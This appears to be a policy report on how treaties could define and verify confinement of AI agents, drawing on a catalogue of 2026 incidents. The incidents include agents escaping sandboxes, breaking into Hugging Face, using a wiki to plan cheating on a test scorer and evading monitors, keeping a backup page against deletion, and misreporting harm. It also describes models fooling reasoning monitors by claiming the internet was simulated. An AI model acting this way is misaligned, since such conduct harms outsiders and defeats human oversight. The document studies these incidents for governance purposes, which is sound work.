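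These findings support a results rule only in part. The most common harm was lost data (32 of the 72 incidents), and when a user's own agent deletes a database, the user rarely has a dispute with a foreign state. Breaches of containment, which are more likely to affect outsiders, made up 10 of the 72. The evidence is also limited because language models assigned the causes, although a second, blind labelling matched the first on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases.

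### When a state answers for a company's agent

States aren't normally responsible for what private companies do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for its own organs and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A company that tests or sells an agent on its own behalf usually fits neither description.

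A state can still be at fault for failing to prevent harm, under a duty lawyers call due diligence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

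In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN, including experts from China, Russia and the United States, agreed on a similar norm for computer networks, under which states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts with information and communications technology. A later group explained in 2021 that a state should take reasonable steps to end such an act once it learns of it, but need not monitor all activity on its networks. The norm is voluntary, but France and the Netherlands consider due diligence online a legal duty. The United Kingdom and Israel have doubted that states have yet accepted it as one.

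The norm fits AI agents poorly. Strictly speaking, only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act, so one company's agent breaking into another company might not count. A state also has the duty only once it knows about the act. If the nightly job in the hosting example started to damage computers in a fourth country, the traffic would come from the country where the rented server is. That state would receive the first complaint, although its company only rented out a machine. The developer's state and the customer's state might never hear of the damage.

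Due diligence also requires only reasonable care, so a state that took it owes nothing even if the damage is enormous. A rule based purely on results would need strict liability, which applies without fault. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes a launching state pay for any damage that its space object causes on the ground, even if a private company built it. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981.

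That precedent worked largely because nobody doubted whose satellite it was. An agent that uses a copied key on a rented server is harder to attribute, and its own account may not help. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Press reports are unreliable too. The researchers corrected 76 of their 253 records. They also dropped a report that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, because the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error.

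Weak attribution also reduces the incentive to prevent harm. If an incident would cause $100 million in damage and victims could prove its source one time in five, the responsible state would expect to pay $20 million. That state would have no financial reason to spend $30 million on a precaution that reliably prevented the incident, even though doing so would save the world a net $70 million. Liability also comes only after the damage, so it is a poor remedy when a hospital loses its records or a power grid fails.

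### A ban on systems that could break out

People who expect an AI system to cause irreversible harm want to act before it exists. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would have states prevent the creation of superintelligence for 20 years. Its prohibitions include AI systems that can improve other AI systems and systems capable of breaking out of their environment. The reasoning is that every other safeguard depends on the system staying where the safeguard applies. On this view, a confinement treaty would allow dangerous systems to be built and regulate only where they operate.

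MIRI, whose draft treaty limits training, argues for a halt on similar grounds. Its researchers say that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system the goals its makers intend, and that such a system would find flaws in its confinement that its designers missed. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure with such a system might leave nobody able to try again.

The capability rule also covers harm that people direct AI to cause. Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?*, an opinion piece that calls for a freeze on frontier development, reports that apparent amateurs have used AI to hack more than 100 companies, for as little as $50 per successful break-in. In such cases the weights may never leave their approved location, so a custody treaty would not help.

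Limiting capability would probably do little to prevent everyday accidents. In ROGUE-AI, differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. Weaker models also reproduced 23 mistakes that the current models had avoided. Supporters of a halt could fairly answer that they worry about an agent that deliberately defeats its safeguards, and accidents such as lost databases are weak evidence about that risk.

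"Able to break out" also has no meaning until someone specifies what the model would break out of. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service with an internet connection. The same models might have failed on a machine with no network device, so whether they fall under the ban depends on the environment as much as on the models. A strict reading would prohibit any model that can escape some sandbox in common use. That would now include at least one model OpenAI has released, if GPT-5.6 Sol could have escaped without help from the unreleased model, though the rule might have seemed to concern future systems when ControlAI published its plan.

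### What the computability argument proves

Some opponents of confinement claim that mathematics has already settled the matter. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the theory of computation to argue that no program could reliably contain a superintelligent system. Their argument, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can determine, for every program P and every input D, whether running P on D will harm people, and that it always answers correctly in a finite time.
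2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, B, that first runs T on I in a harmless simulation and then, if that run ever ends, does something harmful.
3. B causes harm if T eventually stops on I, and causes none if T runs forever.
4. By applying Harm to B, we could therefore find out whether any program T stops on any input I.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every T and I. Harm therefore cannot exist.

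A superintelligent system could in principle run any program, including one like B. Software that had to predict harm before letting the system act would therefore give a wrong answer or never finish in at least some cases.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker could still approve some programs, reject others and return no answer for the rest. A developer could run only the approved programs and accept the loss of some harmless ones. The proof also doesn't depend on superintelligence, since B can be short and simple. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen used similar reasoning to show that no program can detect every computer virus without error, and companies still find antivirus software useful.

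Limits on the system also change the result. If a machine always switches itself off after 1,000 steps, an observer can learn everything it will do on a given input by simulating 1,000 steps. Any real computer also has finite memory. With n bits it has at most 2^n states, so a closed program without random choices that is still running after 2^n steps has repeated a state and will run forever. The theorem therefore does not apply to such a machine, but with only 300 bits of memory this check could take about 2 × 10^90 steps, far too many to carry out.

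Most important for a treaty, confinement doesn't require anyone to predict harm. An engineer who removes a network device doesn't need to know what the agent would have sent. A monitor of the kind Schneider analysed only has to recognise a forbidden action before it happens. Turing's theorem doesn't make either safeguard fail, but either can fail because it was badly designed or because the agent persuades a person.

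The argument is also a problem for the capability rule. If B breaks out of its environment instead of doing harm, the same five steps show that no general test can determine whether a program will ever break out. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that people may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. A ban on dangerous capability would therefore have to rely on measurable substitutes, such as the computation used in training or results on a fixed set of tests.

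### Containment, control and layers of defence

A contained agent may still be out of control in other respects. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the July incident from 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. Confinement is mostly about constraining the system. An agent that stays in its sandbox but secretly falsifies its test results would satisfy the isolation definition, even though nobody was directing it.

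Verma (2026) makes a related point in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. She argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. This counts against relying on confinement alone, but not against having a boundary, since an inspector needs detection to know that an agent has crossed one.

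Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN brief as finding simultaneous failures in four layers: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The brief concludes that developers need to combine several layers of safeguards. Digital Trends reports that the panel "wants" measures such as tighter tool access, activity logs and kill switches, but the panel's own page on the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes it as reviewing options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power without issuing recommendations.

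ROGUE-AI gives a rough idea of how much each layer of defence helps. With checks on tools, such as spending caps and lists of permitted actions, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions (4%) across the five models. When the researchers adapted the attacks to those checks, harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions (28%). No harm occurred in 135 sessions where a simulated user was asked to confirm risky actions, but the researchers did not test attacks adapted to this defence. Confirmation also made agents less useful. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) with no defence.

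The adapted attacks came from people, but the UN panel is more worried that agents will come to understand their safeguards and plan around them. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, doubts that layers of safeguards borrowed from other industries will be enough if that happens. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. Its preliminary report in July found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to Rudaw. Supporters of a halt can reasonably cite this finding as a reason not to build more capable agents, and supporters of layers can cite it as a reason not to depend on any single barrier.

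### Where these rules still need a boundary

Under a results rule, governments would have to decide which harmless incidents companies must report. A duty to report damage would not have required OpenAI to report anything in late May, when its staff noticed the disallowed internet access, although a warning would have been most useful then. The UN panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, so companies would need to share reports of their near misses. An incident without damage is a near miss only if the agent did something it was not supposed to do, so the reporting rule has to define what agents are not supposed to do.

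One such case is ROGUE-AI's replication of an incident at an Australian government health portal, which gave agents a browser with a saved sign-in. The five models entered the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. It is unclear whether anyone suffered damage in such a case, but the permission definition identifies the act an investigator would want to know about.

Strict liability would also need a rule for tracing outside accounts and programs to the state that must pay. The Space Liability Convention does this with the concepts of a space object and a launching state. For agents, the nearest equivalent is the revocability definition's list of everything an agent has started, with a responsible party for each item.

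A capability rule needs a boundary in its tests. To test whether a model can break out, testers must choose a sandbox, state what the model may reach and decide what counts as getting out. They must also confine the model during the test, because it might succeed. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has pointed to a call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. If breaking out of a sandbox were one of those thresholds, two states that used different sandboxes could test the same model and disagree about whether states should meet.

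## Which boundaries AI agents crossed in 2026

Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened in testing or training, where someone had already decided what the agent should be able to reach. We can therefore compare the intended boundary with the one the agent crossed, and see under which of the four definitions the event would count as a failure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In OpenAI's July test of hacking ability, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, in a sandbox that was supposed to block access to the internet and OpenAI's internal systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

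At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. From 9 to 13 July, they stored credentials and other files in an account belonging to a customer of another company, which OpenAI does not name. They entered a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it to relay their traffic. OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

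METR and Redwood Research found that 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents got online, and staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later.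 On 20 July they connected the test to the attack.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. As far as OpenAI can confirm, this was the first time its agents wrote to an outside platform. It has found no link between that run and the July attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in a cybersecurity test. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop it, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also recounts.

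What the agents had made remained after the test was stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found a key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access, which nobody had granted them. On 20 July, OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages.

### Tests that were online by mistake

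OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. By 24 July Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth in a batch of records it had missed. In all four, an outside company called Irregular had built the test, and the prompt wrongly ruled out internet access.

| Model | Effect on outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
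|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Gained administrator access to an outside system, changed its account settings and read one person's private information | Treated the system as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and user data from a real company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Argued that the internet was simulated and continued |
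| Unreleased research model | Broke into a company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that in the January run, the model accidentally disabled its intended target and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from leaving. It then reached the outside system. The session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget.

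On 27 July, Anthropic wrote to Irregular and the three organisations known at that point. It could reach only two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months, while the fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed for about seven. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious as these four.

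In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in its assessment of 9 September. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model wrote more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may also have stopped by chance, since it continued its attack in most reruns.

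OpenAI had a similar case in a test by Irregular. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, its models broke into a real website that had the same name as the test's fictional company. Meta has also said that one of its models broke into a real system during pre-release testing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the victim was a real company, and the publication had earlier traced breaches at three laboratories to one test supplier.

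### Tests that were online on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected agents to the internet in July and turned off their cybersecurity safeguards. It wanted them to attack a simulated network. Nobody told them to avoid the rest of the internet or explained how they could use it. According to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), the agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

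AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to get malicious code into a public software project. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside companies and used a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. AISI found these actions itself and published them in early August, at most about five weeks after they happened. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to warn the users they had contacted.

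Anthropic's disclosures of 9 October also involve agents that were allowed online, some in tests on real websites and some in its staff's own use of Claude. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes several cases. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the site and ran its calculation on the university's server anyway. An unreleased model could not open a test copy of a government form, so it went to the real site and submitted the form there. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older public model, sent a police force an invented sighting in an unsolved murder. The police system classed the message as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

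The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* also reports that agents filed 20 visa applications with the US State Department. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them. Anthropic found these cases in late September, during the review it had begun in July, and told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 8 October. It is not clear how long before September the agents acted.

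Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Anthropic, writing about the cases, described "minimal real-world impact", while the White House described "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government systems. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an act can lack permission and still do almost no damage.

### Training runs and daily work

OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers as a message board for about two months. Fortune (2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 edits and exchanged advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

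The wiki's administrator began deleting the pages in June. One agent responded by creating a backup page that would be among the last deleted, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Independent researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective made the episode public on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

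The fastest detection came on 20 September, after an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its sandbox's network filter and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert followed about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI reported no damage to outsiders and decided not to resume training that model.

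An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident on 18 November, a few weeks after it happened.

### Chinese models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the clearest Chinese case of the year. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that during Frontier Security's test, the model got online, downloaded the answers from GitHub and read the solution. It did not attack anyone. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration flaw and records no direct harm.

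According to Callahan, in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*, Frontier Security blames the escape on the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI blames the way Frontier Security configured the test. Under the isolation definition, AISI's explanation is enough, because a properly closed sandbox would have contained even a model with no guardrails.

Alibaba researchers reported an earlier case, involving their agent ROME, in a paper released at the end of 2025. Alibaba's cloud firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team found that the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which its task required.

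### Whether any weights left

No company has confirmed that a model's weights left its control in any of these incidents, but only Anthropic has come close to ruling it out. Its July report says that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" in any of the three incidents known at the time, a phrase that most naturally means copying its own weights out. Anthropic found the January case later, so the statement does not cover it.

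It is less clear whether OpenAI's model weights were copied. The timeline in its technical report covers April to 20 July in detail and records no copying, but that is not the same as a denial. Copying is a reasonable concern because on 19 July the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model and closely related models. It later moved them to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them. OpenAI could have taken these steps in response to a theft or only to prevent one.

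Theft of the weights looks unlikely because the known downloads were too small. The largest file whose size the timeline gives was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. OpenAI could settle the question by saying whether the weights were taken.

### The incidents under the four definitions

In the table below, isolation counts as breached only if an agent got online during work meant to be offline. Revocability counts as breached only if an agent left behind something that the developer did not know about or could not end.

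| Incident | Custody | Isolation | Permission | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Unclear | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and research model | No breach | Breach | Breach | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| OpenAI, test by Irregular | No breach | Breach | Breach | Unclear |
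| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Breach | Unclear |
| AISI's tests | No breach | No breach | Breach | Unclear |
| Kimi K3 | Unclear | Breach | Unclear | No breach |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | No breach | Unclear | Breach | Breach |
| OpenAI's training run of 20 September | No breach | Breach | Breach | Unclear |
| Anthropic's October disclosures | No breach | No breach | Breach | Unclear |
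| OpenAI, email scripts | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |

The custody column contains no confirmed breach. Apart from Anthropic's first three incidents, "no breach" is inferred from what the agents are known to have done. Kimi K3's result is unclear because Moonshot publishes the model's weights, and a treaty might exempt published models. Too little is known about Meta's case to fill in more than the permission column.

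**Isolation in the misconfigured tests.** Under the isolation definition, the open path to the internet is itself the breach, and the people who ran the test are responsible for it. One could object that Anthropic's models breached nothing, because there was no barrier between them and the internet. The Next Web takes roughly this view and places the fault in the supply of tests instead of in four separate models. But if an open path did not count as a breach, the definition would reward carelessness, since a developer could avoid every breach of isolation by never building a barrier.

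It is unclear whether everyone meant these tests to be offline. A person familiar with them told Axios that the sandboxes had internet access to make the results realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. If that is right, Irregular may have run an online test while Anthropic believed it had ordered an offline one. An inspector who relied on intentions would have to choose between two sincere accounts. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* describes the mismatch: "The instructions described one set of boundaries while the technology enforced another."

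**Isolation in AISI's tests.** The agents crossed no network boundary, because AISI had given them internet access. Under a rule that all tests without safeguards must be offline, AISI would have been in breach in every run, including the 112 in which no agent did anything wrong. Under the permission definition, only the other ten runs count as breaches, so the two definitions give different results for more than nine-tenths of the runs.

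The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's October disclosures, most of which came from work that was supposed to be online. In the German wiki case, it is unclear whether isolation applied, because OpenAI allowed some of its training runs limited web access, and permission to read a page does not imply permission to write on it.

**Permission on public websites.** AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, but it could not have given them permission to deceive GitHub's users. GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service. If a treaty prohibited only entry into closed systems, creating a false identity on GitHub would probably not be a violation, but using another laboratory's token still would be. The count of 19 could then fall considerably.

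Anyone may edit the German wiki, so the agents' first posts arguably had the owner's permission. That argument no longer held once the administrator began deleting the pages, because an agent that makes a backup to outlast the deletions knows, or should know, that the owner objects. Anyone may also send a message through a public police form, but not a made-up one. In another of the October cases, Haiku 4.5 also lacked the user's permission, because it was told to fill in a form without submitting it.

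Kimi K3 read answers that anyone could download, so no outside owner had denied it access. Part of the dispute with AISI is whether Frontier Security had forbidden internet use or merely failed to plan for it. The agent of 20 September may also have used a chatbot that was open to everyone, but it still crossed a boundary, because OpenAI ran the sandbox and had tried to block the connection.

The question arises in ordinary use, as in the incident at an Australian government health portal that Wang and colleagues rebuilt offline. The portal had given the saved sign-in to a person. There was a breach if that person had merely left it in the browser, but not if they had passed it on to the agent.

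**Revocability.** The January run changed an outside system's settings to make that system easier to reach, and Anthropic learned of this only in August. Mythos 5 had opened an email account and an account for publishing software. The registry's security system removed the harmful software after about an hour, long before Anthropic knew of it. It is not known whether anything remained after the runs by Opus 4.7 and the research model.

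AISI deserves credit for tracing what its agents had left on GitHub and having it removed, but it needed GitHub's help and has not published how long the clean-up took. The false police tip could not be traced at first because Haiku 4.5 had left the name and contact fields blank.

Nothing is publicly known to have remained after the 20 September run, so the only question is whether two and a half hours was quick enough. That would be within a one-day limit but longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI now allows its staff for the most serious alerts.

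The agent that wrote scripts for copying email but never ran them counts as confined under all four definitions, since it sent no messages and touched nothing outside. OpenAI still considered the case worth publishing. If the scripts had run once, the agent would have been in breach under the permission definition, but by then the recipient would already have had the email.

### How long the incidents went unnoticed

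| Incident | Who noticed | Time from the first known act |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 2 days after the intrusion began |
| | OpenAI, on 19 July | 8 days after the intrusion began; 11 after the agents got online |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic, in late July | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's January incident | Anthropic, in August | About 7 months |
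| AISI's tests | AISI, by early August | At most about 5 weeks |
| German wiki | The wiki's administrator, by June | Not known |
| OpenAI's run of 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring | 12 minutes, plus 2.5 hours to stop the run |

Live monitoring explains most of the difference between detection times of 12 minutes and seven months. Anthropic found its incidents by reading old records, and probably would not have looked in July if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. The September training run is more encouraging, but the weak point there was stopping the agent after its behavior had been noticed.

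Monitoring can also fail when it relies on what the model writes. Anthropic used its own incidents to test new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They missed Mythos 5's behaviour because they too accepted its argument that the internet was simulated. Other monitors, which block actions during a run, caught such behaviour reliably.

### What the record leaves out

Developers had switched off the usual safeguards in most of the serious cases, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often customers' agents do such things. Anthropic calculates that the cybersecurity filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. The October cases are a partial exception because Haiku 4.5 is a public model and some of the behaviour occurred in daily work, but the harm was much smaller.

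The counts don't give a usable rate either. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, whereas AISI found ten in 122, or about one in 12, which is roughly 1,900 times the rate. Much of this gap probably arises because all of AISI's runs had internet access, while Anthropic searched every run that might have had it. A fairer comparison would require knowing how many of Anthropic's runs actually had access.

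Simulations allow a more controlled comparison between models. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

Almost everything known about the incidents comes from companies reporting on themselves. Anthropic revised its account of its models' motives within six weeks, and OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki until outsiders published. The Next Web reports that researchers claim OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other sites that the company had not disclosed. Outside review has helped but has limits. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only activity from 7 to 13 July. METR (2026) acknowledges that its data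 was missing a small part of the relevant activity, and that there was so much data that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Disclosure is slow as well as selective. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the security company Manifold's list of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first act to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells AI security, so it has an interest in the subject, but its figures fit the cases above. Incomplete disclosure also makes the definitions harder to apply, because an inspector who doesn't know the cause often cannot tell whether an agent broke through a barrier or found none.

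Incidents that nobody noticed are missing. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected Anthropic's models, and few developers could search 481 million records to find such cases. The shortage of Chinese incidents is also hard to interpret. Kimi K3's escape became public because an American firm tested the model, whose weights anyone can download, and ROME's became public because its developers chose to describe it. A laboratory that keeps its weights and test records private could have had several such incidents without outsiders learning of them.

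## Whether rival states could agree on a definition and check it

Gaps in the public record inconvenience researchers, and they could also prevent a treaty between the United States and China. Each government would need to know that the other had promised the same thing and was keeping its promise.

### What the two governments have agreed

The first formal US-China talks on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. Later in 2024, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

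US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks when they resumed in September 2026. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, but the American one uses "SI" ("super intelligence") wherever the Chinese one uses "AI".

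President Trump prefers the new term "super intelligence", and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", and it continued to write "artificial intelligence". The difference hardly matters while both governments mean the whole technology, but it could matter a great deal in a treaty. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a state could argue that a clause on "super intelligence incidents" did not cover the agents of 2026.

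The word "incident" is a more immediate problem. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define it. The matching Chinese clause doesn't define it either, and neither clause mentions containment. Stan reports that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed for the same article, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital.

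These thresholds would give different results even in simple cases:

| Threshold | An agent enters a foreign company's systems and does little damage | Someone steals a model's weights and has not yet used them |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to national security | Depends on the company and on who decides | Probably reportable |
| Unauthorised access by an agent | Reportable | Reportable only if an agent did it |
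| Serious physical or economic harm | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |

Triolo points out that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The July break-in at Hugging Face probably fell below the reporting thresholds in American state laws, so the US government might have had no report to pass on.

In November the two governments moved closer to cooperating on AI, but their plans did not become more precise. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with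 Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

Bessent also announced an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions". An automated decision about fuel deliveries would fall under the first description but probably not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the governments left the understanding out of everything they published after the talks, so no written statement shows which he meant. Udinmwen (2026),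 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

### Whether they want the same thing confined

China's guidance describes the danger more fully than any of the joint announcements. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national committee on cybersecurity standards first published in September 2024, warns that AI might in future acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself and try to take control from people. A second version, in 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework is not law, and it contains no test that an inspector could apply.

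The reference to outside resources is the part closest to the revocability definition. The rented server in the hosting example is an outside resource, but a Chinese official could reasonably say that the agent did not acquire it on its own, because an employee had asked for a website. That argument would be harder to make for the nightly job and the copied key.

Bessent has raised a similar worry, saying that future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Both governments can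 use the phrase "human control" without choosing whether it means that a person approves each important action, which resembles the permission definition, or that a person can stop the system, which resembles revocability.

The United States and China are furthest apart on custody of model weights. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes open-source AI as part of China's appeal to other countries. The United States is trying to stop its technology from reaching China, including by routes that a custody rule would not cover. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that in September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests.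 A company can train its own model on such answers and reproduce some of the original's abilities while the original weights stay where they were.

Isolation during tests looks like the easiest thing to agree on, because it restricts neither side's products and Bessent already expects to exchange testing methods. Both states may also accept revocability, since it would let China keep publishing weights and the United States keep selling agents.

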